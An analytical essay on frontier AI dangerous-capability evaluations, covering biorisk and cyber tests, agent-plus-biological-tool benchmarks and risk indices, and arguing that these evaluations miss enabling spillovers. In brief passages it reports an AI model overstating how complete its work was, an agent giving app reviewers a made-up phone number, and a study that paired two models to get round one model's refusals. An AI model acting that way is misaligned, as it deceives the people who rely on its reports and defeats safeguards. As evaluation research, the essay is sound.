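Developers mostly test what a frontier model can do itself and how much it helps the person using it. They also look for one enabling effect, a very large speedup in AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, hundreds of times the 0.3% that AlphaEvolve's better scheduling might add at Google. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports testing whether a model has made something dangerous easier in a distant field through tools that other people later built.

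### What the companies' frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds in four areas. One covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that could help well-funded teams develop new ones. A third covers AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it. The fourth, "Automated R&D in key domains", covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

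This last threshold comes closest to covering enabling spillovers because it concerns what happens to a whole field, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research against it. Anthropic's reasons are that AI research probably suits current models' strengths, is "more tractable to assess" than other fields, and could by itself bring on all the other threats very quickly. Those are good reasons to start with AI research, but energy, robotics and weapons research remain untested, even though the policy names them as fields where sudden progress could be dangerous.

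Ordinary benchmark scores don't fill this gap. In the results Anthropic published with *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scores 64.9% on a simulated robotics benchmark, and no other model in the comparison exceeds 39.4%. This is a big improvement in direct task performance, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether robotics laboratories are making faster progress.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement under the framework it revised in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A capability must meet five criteria before OpenAI treats it as relevant to risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* lists them as plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. A distant spillover could easily meet all of these except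 "measurable".

OpenAI puts some risks that fail that criterion on a second list of research categories, which covers dangers it can't yet test well, such as an AI system copying itself without permission. The examples The Decoder gives don't include distant spillovers.

Google DeepMind's thresholds also cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. All three companies therefore start from a short list of severe harms and ask whether their own model makes any of those harms more likely.

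### Sorting the tests

Developers publish their results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. The table sorts the main risk tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September.

| What testers measure | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Direct task performance | Virology questions, biological sequence design, cyberattack tasks | Virology and laboratory questions, biological prediction, cyberattack tasks, AI engineering tasks |
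| Uplift to a person | Expert ratings, uplift trials, a team exercise | Earlier laboratory studies with people |
| Enabling effects | Pace of Anthropic's own AI progress | Inferred from the AI engineering tasks |

Direct tests make up most of both cards. Some of them give the model specialised biological AI tools, so they test the model and the tools together.

### Question sets and agent tasks

The simplest direct test is a set of questions with known answers. One that OpenAI uses has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, and a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.8%.

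Even a simple score requires judgement, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit on what the model might know. On a 60-question set about hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, or by 16 questions. Astra exceeded the expert baseline of 80% only when refusals were counted as correct.

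In an agent task, the model gets a goal, a computer and several hours to work. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the model gets measurements for a set of RNA sequences and has to predict the measurements for other sequences and design better ones. Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th-percentile human score on prediction.

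Anthropic chose this task partly because sequence design is an early step in many possible threats, so a model that got better at it would raise the risk from all of them. Anthropic therefore does consider enabling effects when deciding what to test, but the test itself measures how well the model does one task.

Agent tasks can also give much more direct evidence of danger than questions can. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used web browser without giving it any ideas or expert guidance. Astra found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

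Some of these tests compare a general model with a narrow tool. In a DNA-design test that OpenAI is now retiring, Astra competed with Ledidi, a freely available program built for that kind of design. Astra won only 11% of the time, far below the 90% that OpenAI would have seen as a warning sign. The result is good evidence that Astra adds little to what designers can already do. But it also means that a free specialised program did far better than one of the most capable general models, and the assessment uses that program's ability only as a baseline.

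### Trials with people

In a 2025 uplift trial, Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. People using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, point out that this puts the threshold at 125%, and that Anthropic did not say whether a score could exceed 100%.

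For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes an exercise that paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, while the other three had general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

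The result suggests that a model can help people work in a neighbouring field, though the spillovers that matter here are between more distant fields. It is only weak evidence of how much the model helped, because there were just five teams and Anthropic does not describe a group working without AI. The exercise measured the gap between generalists and specialists when both had AI help. Participants' guesses about how they would have done without it are a poor substitute for a comparison group.

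Anthropic also asks experts to try to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps "in adjacent domains". So the uplift tests detect some help across fields, but only if it comes directly from the model and concerns a threat already under study.

Evaluations account less well for other tools. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task using the internet, and 20% succeed if they also have a model. A new narrow tool then triples both rates, to 30% and 60%. The model still doubles the success rate, so the ratio measure of uplift stays the same even though three times as many people can now do the task. The difference measure grows from 10 to 30 percentage points, but a reader could mistakenly credit the model with all of that growth.

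A baseline fixed in the past can avoid this problem in principle. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing today's abilities with those in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline excludes AI tools released since then, so their contribution would count as a gain. In practice, assessors can't easily run this experiment, so they have to judge what a team could have done in 2023.

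### AI research is the main exception

AI that speeds up AI research enables work in every field where people use AI. Anthropic considers its threshold for this met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress is twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much, with automated research plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase.

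If developers use three times as much computing in a normal year and get three times as much out of each unit, they make a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. The difference is large, since by the formula Tadepalli uses, doubling the pace of software progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour.

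Anthropic gives the most weight to its own staff's experience. They used Mythos 5.1 extensively before its release, and Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. For example, the model often stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how much of its work was complete.

Anthropic also has a test called CoBench, in which a model works in a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and tries to diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The company no longer runs many of its older automated tests of AI research, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on them.

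Anthropic estimates the pace of progress by combining many benchmark results into one index and looking for a change in its trend. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 (plausible range 158.2 to 169.0), and Claude Opus 5, the previous frontier model, scored 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1). These ranges overlap too much to distinguish the two models with any confidence, but a sustained doubling of the pace should become visible over several models. Anthropic also has unpublished indicators, but it warns that they lag, so it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration.

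Surveys are less reliable. Anthropic's technical staff reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, suspects that the staff's estimates were too high. It judged that the new model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers.

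Frontier AI evaluations leave a lot to judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached the company's earlier AI-research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI relies more on direct tests. In its main one, a model has to find the causes of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78%, below OpenAI's warning line. In another test, the model has to train a small language model as quickly as possible on one chip, though OpenAI notes that success doesn't show the model can run training at the largest scale. Measuring parts of the job is much easier than measuring the pace of research, but someone then has to estimate how much a better debugger would speed up everything else.

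Anthropic's approach has an important advantage for detecting spillovers, because a company that watches the overall pace of research could notice an acceleration without having predicted its cause. The effect of a new proof checker or chip-design program would show up in that pace if it were large enough.

However, the threshold itself would probably not count it, because Anthropic separates automated research from other causes of faster progress, including more computing power. Graphics chips, perhaps the most important spillover in the history of AI, would therefore not have counted. This makes sense for a policy about the dangers of Anthropic's own models, but it means that even the best existing test of an enabling effect excludes most narrow tools.

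It would also be hard to copy the approach in other fields. Anthropic can survey its own researchers and read its own logs, but it can't do the same at a robotics company, let alone in a foreign weapons programme.

### Which criticisms are about spillovers?

Researchers have criticised these evaluations on many grounds, but they mainly question whether a high score means that the model could cause harm in the real world. Most of their criticisms would stand even if enabling spillovers did not exist.

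Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already matched or beaten expert scores on most of the public question sets. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is harder to interpret, because building a weapon also takes physical skill and a laboratory. Ho and Berg also found that developers described many of their other tests too vaguely for outsiders to judge.

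Some of this is out of date. OpenAI now draws on laboratory studies with people, and its newer biology tests use unpublished experimental results, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. But scores are still hard to interpret. Anthropic plans to retire one of its biology tests because it increasingly doubts that good scores mean the designs would work.

Ho and Berg also criticize a popular question set in which the model has to find errors introduced into published laboratory procedures. In reality, somebody could just look up the correct version. This criticism bears more directly on narrow tools, because to know what a model adds, a tester has to know what people can already get elsewhere, including from other programs. Ho and Berg caution that they looked mostly at language models, and that biological design tools might do more to make the worst harms more severe.

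*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what a model can do. Developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble the test, which inflates scores. A capable agent may also fail because of a trivial obstacle, such as a website's check that its visitor is human. The paper proposes giving an agent a long, messy task in the real world and studying closely what happens.

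In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also gave Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number. The experiment cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and most of the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

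Open-world evaluations give a better idea of what an agent can do outside a laboratory. Four weeks before publishing, Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple that app stores should prepare for large numbers of automated submissions. But the warning was about the task they had tested. An open-world evaluation can show that an agent is better at publishing apps than anyone had realised without showing who will use those apps, or for what purpose.

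*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to discussing the spillover problem. It says methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for frontier systems whose abilities depend on the tools connected to them and on the other systems that use their outputs. It adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An assessor without such a list is unlikely to think of a use two fields away. This criticism supports the claim that assessors aren't looking for distant uses, but it doesn't establish how many such uses exist.

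The most specific admission comes from Anthropic, which writes that its automated biology tests may not capture the risk from "improvements in general capabilities that make biological research more productive". A model that makes ordinary biologists faster could also make dangerous research easier, even if it scores no higher on any question about weapons. Anthropic tries to compensate by having experts and non-experts work with the model, but it doesn't measure the productivity of biological research the way it measures the productivity of its own research.

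### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the Code lists interactions with other AI systems and access to tools, including other AI models, among the possible sources of severe risk. Under the Code, developers should test a model with tools and supporting software like those it will be used with, and do some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities.

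A developer who tested only a bare model would therefore fall short of the Code if customers were going to connect that model to other software. This requirement addresses spillovers that arise when people combine a model with a tool, but it does much less about the other routes. If a biologist uses a model to write a specialised program and chemists later adopt it, the model may never interact with the program again. The Code's duties also fall on developers of general-purpose models, so most makers of narrow tools have none.

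Companies have begun to adapt to the Code and California's AI law. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit both. The framework's risk tiers again cover a short list of direct harms: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Why developers test models directly

Developers have good reasons for this focus. A tester can give the same 322 questions to every new model and compare the results with each other and with those of experts. Open-world tests already make such comparisons harder. Kapoor and colleagues accept that they can't cleanly rank models, because performance may vary more between runs of the same agent than between two agents. A spillover is even harder to test, because it happens only once and nobody can rerun history without the tool.

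Direct tests also make it clear who should act. OpenAI built Astra, can restrict it and can answer for what it does. Responsibility for a spillover is usually much less clear. AlphaFold, for example, depended on other people's experiments, and many papers may have drawn on its predictions without citing it. If one of those papers contributed to something harmful, it would be very hard to say how much of the harm was due to AlphaFold, or what Google DeepMind should have done differently.

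Test results have also led to action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High level, and during development as well for one that reaches the Critical level. In 2026, test results and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, Astra. The company encrypted copies of the model, limited early use by staff and paused any work with it that didn't meet the new rules. A company seems very unlikely to take such steps because of a statistical estimate that some of a model's effects would eventually appear in other fields.

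A test result doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on it, though. GovAI recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Its current policy includes recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

Direct performance can also be a rough guide to enabling effects. A general-purpose model won't help many people build tools if it can't write working software, but it probably will if it writes excellent software. Direct performance is a less reliable guide for narrow tools. Groth's star-matching algorithm was just as accurate before anyone thought of using it to identify sharks, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed that use.

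### Do evaluations "systematically miss" spillovers?

A chemist might use a frontier model to write a free program for simulating battery materials, and engineers on the other side of the world might use that program to make military drones fly much further. The model's developer would have finished its tests before the program existed. Its trials with human participants would have covered biological weapons, and its measures of AI research wouldn't change. By the time the developer tested its next model, the program would be among the tools already available to everyone.

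The omission follows from testing one company's model, before release, against a list of known threats, rather than from any single careless decision. In that sense, it is fair to call the omission systematic in the published evaluations. Tests of AI research and tests that give models access to other tools are partial exceptions. The latter could catch more spillovers if developers repeated them as new tools came out.

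The claim that risk assessment misses distant spillovers is harder to support, because it implies that there was something serious to find. None of these critics identifies a case where a frontier model passed its evaluations and then caused severe harm through such a spillover. A case like this might be hard to recognise, so the lack of one is only mildly reassuring. Developers may also know more than they publish. Anthropic removes many of its measures of research acceleration from its public reports, and OpenAI shares its detailed biological threat scenarios only with selected outsiders because the details could help an attacker.

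## What changes when a general-purpose agent can operate narrow tools?

An AI agent is a general-purpose model set up to plan, use other software and carry out many steps with little supervision. It can do some of the work that used to require a specialist, so a narrow tool may become useful to many more people who couldn't have operated it themselves, even if the tool hasn't improved.

To use scientific software, people often have to know which program suits their problem, prepare the data in the right format, run the program by typing commands, and judge whether the output makes sense. Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of getting each of these four steps right. The chance of getting all four right is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If an agent raises the chance at each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 66%, even though the tool is no more accurate and the agent hasn't discovered anything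 about the science.

In a harmless example from robotics, Anthropic reports that a general-purpose model with no robotics training can, on a good run, write and download its own tools and slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze. A model's score in these tests depended as much on the robot's body and the control interface as on the model. Testers therefore need to know which robot a model would be using to assess what it can do in robotics.

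### The developers' own warning

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, applies this reasoning to biology. The Forum is an industry body of frontier model developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Biological AI tools, such as AlphaFold, are models trained on biological data for a specialised task. The Forum warns that combining agents with these tools may create capabilities "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation".

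The Forum has two concerns. The first is that more people could use narrow tools, because an agent could help non-specialists choose a tool, fix problems and interpret the results. The agent would only need to reduce the expertise required to use existing tools, so this could happen without any advance in biology. The second is that the worst possible harm could become more severe. Experts with agents and tools might do things that nobody can do today, for instance by searching far more possible designs or by coordinating several tools.

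The concern about wider access is easier to support because testers can already check whether agents can operate existing software. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, also considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk. A higher ceiling also requires good enough tools. The tools could improve, but *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies report, found that AI biological models still had limited ability to predict how microbes cause disease.

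The Forum recommends testing agents and biological tools together, including how well agents choose tools and complete long tasks. It also wants developers to monitor agents differently from chatbots, because signs of misuse may be spread across many uses of software rather than appear in one conversation. It thinks safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough on their own.

The brief reports no new experiments, and Forum members have an interest in shaping what governments expect of them. But its main point, that their usual tests could miss something, is inconvenient for developers to admit.

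### What agents did with biological tools

Two public studies have tested this kind of combination. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), by Lee, Worland and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, tested whether agents could select and operate biological tools. The other study is *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its first version, from 2025, covered six models, three of which refused every task. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) extended it to fifteen models.

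| | Lee and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | Seven agents | Fifteen models, set up as agents |
| Tasks | Questions about which tool suits a job, and basic operation of two tools | Planning a protein-design project, and eight separately scored parts of the work |
| Human comparison | None | Eleven specialists, on three of the nine tasks |
| Laboratory check of the results | None | None |

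In the RAND study, many agents scored about 80% on questions that stated what a tool had to do and asked them to name it. Scores mostly fell to between 30% and 70% when the question described a research situation and the agent had to work out what kind of tool would help. Refusals don't explain the whole drop, because models that answered nearly every question also did worse.

This weakness is relevant to distant spillovers. Groth's algorithm couldn't help the whale shark researchers until somebody saw that their problem was matching points. An agent that knows the literature of both fields might make that connection without knowing an astrophysicist. But RAND's agents were less reliable at recognising what kind of tool a problem needed, even within biology.

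The agents generally navigated the software sensibly, but a single mistake in handling data often spoiled the result. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help. Lee and colleagues gave each agent one set of instructions and no further help, so they may have underestimated what an agent could do with a person correcting it. On the other hand, they installed the software beforehand, which spared the agents a step that can be difficult.

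Cai and colleagues also installed the tools in advance. The best models in their study chose suitable tools every time but were much weaker at devising a design strategy. Only Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on each of the eight parts. Its success rates on the parts ranged from 30% to 100%, and multiplying them gives about a 2.7% chance of getting everything right in one attempt. That figure is rough because it assumes that success on one part doesn't affect success on another, and because the testers supplied correct answers from earlier parts where a later one needed them. In a real project, an early mistake could ruin everything after it, though an agent might notice the mistake and go back.

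The specialists averaged 0.55 out of 1 on planning, while the best models scored around 0.9. The specialists had only an hour for the plan, so this comparison may overstate the models' advantage. They did worse than the best models at interpreting a tool's output, but matched or beat every model at running a design tool. Specialists who had used such tools before scored 0.94 at running one, against 0.72 for those who hadn't. This suggests that unfamiliarity with a tool is a barrier even for trained biologists, and one an agent could lower. With only eleven people, though, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

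Seven of the fifteen models in ABLE refused every task, and refusals were also common among the leading commercial models in the RAND study. A refusal may prevent misuse, but it also hides what the model could do. OpenAI's method of counting refusals as correct wouldn't reveal this either, since a model that refused every task would score 100%. The ABLE results therefore describe the models that attempted the tasks, which may not have been the most capable ones.

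Other tests have found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) report in *ABC-Bench* that every agent they tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. The agents did best when they could rely on published knowledge and less well when they had to reason about something new. In *Benchmarking AI Agents on Pathogen Genomic Surveillance*, the company LatchBio reports its own test of agents on work that helps track disease. The agents usually found reasonable tools but often used them with poor scientific judgement. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so some of the weaknesses have probably shrunk.

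### Is laboratory skill still the bottleneck?

Getting a program to run is much easier than producing a working design. A biological tool can return a protein that looks plausible on a computer but does nothing in a cell, and even a good design still has to be made. Lee and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether the agents' designs would function, and Cai and colleagues did no laboratory work, partly for safety.

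Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that most of the difficulty lies in the later work. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. She describes a Soviet weapons plant that received samples and extensive written instructions from the institute that had developed a weapon. The plant's staff still needed five years to produce the weapon, and they couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until the institute's scientists came to work alongside them. She adds that beginners can't tell when an AI system's advice is wrong, and that a weapons programme has many stages, each needing different skills.

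The Soviet case is strong evidence that written instructions weren't enough, because the people who struggled were professionals with state support. But they had nothing like a modern AI model to answer their questions. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They think people can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed, and a model can then pass it on. They base this on past cases and on conversations with three models from 2024. The conversations show what a model can explain, but they are weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with the explanation.

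Trials with beginners so far give each side some support. Language models have helped them a great deal with biological tasks on a computer but only modestly with laboratory work. Automation could narrow that gap because a robot doesn't depend on a person's manual skill, and the robot code in Liu and colleagues' test is an early sign of this. Somebody still has to prepare the materials and work out why an experiment failed.

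Wider access could matter even if laboratory work stays just as hard. Suppose ten experienced teams attempt a difficult laboratory project, each with a 10% chance of success. On average, one succeeds. If agents and design tools allow 200 inexperienced teams to get as far as the laboratory as well, each with a 1% chance, the expected number of successes rises to three. If their chance is only 0.01%, they add almost nothing. The disagreement is largely about the inexperienced teams' chance of success, which neither RAND nor SecureBio tried to measure.

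### When several narrow systems work together

A group of narrow systems might also be able to do things that none of its members can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares this to termites, which can build a mound together even though a single termite may not be able to. The paper points out that a narrow system's limits make it safer, and that combining systems can remove those limits. Its example is a set of programs that each handle one part of chemical research but could together design dangerous compounds, a task far beyond the scope of any one of them.

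Hammond and colleagues call this discussion "necessarily quite speculative". They cite simple robots that built large structures without central coordination, but knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a group with its own abilities or goals, or in which such a group posed an obvious risk.

In 2024 Erik Jones and colleagues paired a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that had fewer. On a task that involved producing insecure code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Tests of either model alone would have badly underestimated what the pair could do. But both were general-purpose language models, and much of the gain came from getting around one model's refusals, so the result doesn't show how much a narrow tool would add to an agent.

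### Testing the parts together

To find out how much combining the agent with the tool adds, testers need to compare four groups: people with neither, people with only the agent, people with only the tool, and people with both. The success rates below are invented.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 5% | 8% |
| With the agent | 10% | 40% |

The tool alone adds 3 percentage points and the agent alone adds 5. If the two effects simply added up, people with both would succeed 13% of the time. They actually succeed 40% of the time, so the other 27 points come from the combination:

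extra effect = both − tool only − agent only + neither = 40 − 8 − 10 + 5 = 27

The agent's measured uplift is 5 points if no participants have the tool and 32 if they all do. The tool's contribution doesn't cancel out when the two groups are compared, because participants without the agent can barely use it. A trial that gave everyone the tool would therefore detect the combined effect, while one that excluded the tool would miss most of it.

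Neither RAND nor SecureBio made all four comparisons. Cai and colleagues tested agents with tools and specialists with tools, but not people working with an agent, which they recommend as a next step. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) makes the broader criticism that earlier tests mostly used tools for secondary steps, so they did not measure how much the tools increase a model's dangerous abilities. That seems a little too strong for ABLE, which did score agents on running a design tool, but it is right that nobody has measured the increase.

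Harmless projects may be the easiest place to start, because models are less likely to refuse them and researchers can publish the details. In *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design*, Kim and Romero (2026) give agents 76 protein-design tasks and compare the agents' results with those of people and of methods that use no language model. The second comparison is especially useful because it indicates how much the specialised software can achieve without an agent.

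Anthropic and OpenAI already give their models biological tools in some tests. According to AI News (2026), Google DeepMind accepts that its general models will become more capable when paired with specialised biology models, and it plans to work on evaluation methods for agents over the next six to twelve months.

Developers can't test every combination of tools. Lee and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,100 biological tools released since 2019. Those tools form about 600,000 pairs and more than 220 million groups of three. Most of these combinations would be useless, but a tester can't know in advance which ones, and new tools keep coming out. Cai and colleagues recommend testing the general skills that agents need to use tools, because tests built around particular programs will soon be out of date.

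A tester could give an agent unfamiliar software from another field and see whether it can work out how the software could be useful. RAND and SecureBio instead gave agents biological tools for biological problems, where an assessor would already know to look. A good score on such a test shows that an agent can operate the tools its testers chose, but not whether it would think to use one from an unrelated field such as astronomy.

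## Who assesses the narrow tools themselves?

Testers who want to pair agents with risky tools first need to know which tools are risky. For most biological AI tools, there is no public evidence that anyone checked before release. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, such as a consultation with biosecurity experts. 2.3% reported testing whether the model could do something dangerous, and 3.2% had any documented safeguards.

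The survey found safeguards for 95% of the frontier language models it covered but only 1.4% of the specialised models. Epoch AI reports these results as percentages, which are precise enough to estimate the number of models behind them.

| | Frontier language models (about 22) | All other models (about 1,174) |
|---|---|---|
| Documented risk assessment | 18 | 12 |
| Reported risk evaluation | 19 | 9 |
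| Documented safeguards | 21 | 17 |

Among more than a thousand models that weren't frontier language models, about nine had a reported test for dangerous abilities. One of these was Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA sequences.

These figures only cover what developers wrote down. Epoch AI used language models to sort through roughly 34,000 search results and extract details from the relevant papers. Its staff then manually checked every entry with a reported safeguard. That would remove false positives, but it wouldn't find safeguards that the language models missed, so the true share could be somewhat higher. The survey also has little information on models that drug companies build for their own use.

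Many of these models probably have little potential for misuse, so a low percentage isn't alarming in itself. A program that helps a detergent enzyme work in cold water, for example, doesn't need a biosecurity expert's review. But prominent models weren't much better protected. Epoch AI classed 72 models as notable, for instance because a leading journal had published them or other researchers had cited them more than 100 times. About 25 of these had safeguards, but if that group included all the frontier language models, only about four of the other 50 had them.

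Part of the gap comes from how developers release their models. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can screen each request. Universities produce most biological models and often publish the code or trained weights, and a developer can't screen requests to a copy on someone else's computer. Some developers, including Evo 2's, instead leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, but anyone with the weights may be able to restore the missing ability with further training. Epoch AI did not assess whether any of the safeguards worked.

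### The Global Risk Index

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools to identify which biological tools deserve the most attention. The team defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They found 1,131 tools and selected 57 for closer assessment. They then rated each one's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into a single score.

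RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Bengio and colleagues report that 61.5% of the high-risk tools were fully open source, which would be eight of the 13.

Almost a quarter of the assessed tools were rated Red, but the assessment covered leading tools, and the share would probably be much lower in a random sample of biological software. A tool can also be rated Red without anyone having shown that it can cause harm. Zakaria describes the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, which could include hands-on tests.

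Outside researchers can't easily check the ratings, for example by testing a Red tool, because the index doesn't name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, point out this omission and take it to be a deliberate precaution. A public list of the most dangerous freely available tools would help people who want to misuse them.

A one-off index also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's survey covers about seventeen months, during which researchers released about 70 new models a month. In June 2026 RAND was developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, that it intends to update continuously. Software will eventually search for new tools, and a language model will read their technical descriptions and help screen them before experts review the most worrying. RAND will publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments.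 It also plans a calculator that will estimate the risk of a developer's model and suggest safeguards, but RAND cautions that the result won't certify the model as safe.

### Function or consequences?

For enabling spillovers, it matters whether such an index rates only what a tool does or also what it makes possible. The Global Risk Index does a little of both. It includes availability, which accounts for how many people could use a tool. Zakaria also lists "risk chain mapping" among its steps, which suggests the team considered where a tool would fit into a longer process.

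But the team looked for biological tools that could contribute to biological harm, so a program from another field would not have entered the sample. They also scored each tool separately. Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss risks at the boundaries between them. Zakaria also warns that risk changes fundamentally once someone connects a tool to general-purpose AI, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants tools tested together with agents.

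*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes a rating scheme that depends more on context. It sets a tool's risk tier from its capability, accessibility and possible consequences together, so the same capability can be in different tiers in different settings. The scheme puts data analysis in its low tier because the risk is indirect, which is sensible for most data-analysis software. But the risk from an enabling spillover is nearly always indirect, so a scheme that discounts indirect risk would tend to give its lowest ratings to the tools behind spillovers.

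Aharony (2026) raises a more basic objection in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, which is that a catalogue can't necessarily establish what a model enables. It can record that the model exists, how large it is and whether its weights are public. Size is an especially poor guide, since larger biological models don't consistently outperform smaller ones. Aharony thinks researchers have published too few direct measurements of what these models can do, and that without them a risk rating may depend too much on developers' own claims.

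Epoch AI's database does show some of what models enable, because it lists which ones developers built from others. Developers made about one in five of the models by training an existing one further for a new task. ESM-2, a model trained on millions of protein sequences, was the starting point for 58 of these, and AlphaFold 2 for seven. An assessor rating a model could use these links to take into account the models built from it. This would cover one of the three routes to a spillover, the use of one tool to build another, but only within biology and only where the developers reported the connection.

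### Which rules reach specialised models?

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A program that only predicts protein shapes doesn't meet this definition, so the Code of Practice doesn't cover its maker.

Evo 2 is a harder case, because biologists can use it for many tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that generates only DNA would not meet the second condition, however large it was. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), note that the Act also exempts models used exclusively for scientific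 research.

Other parts of the Act apply to narrow software, but mainly according to its intended use, such as screening job applicants, so they are poorly suited to assessing spillovers into other fields.

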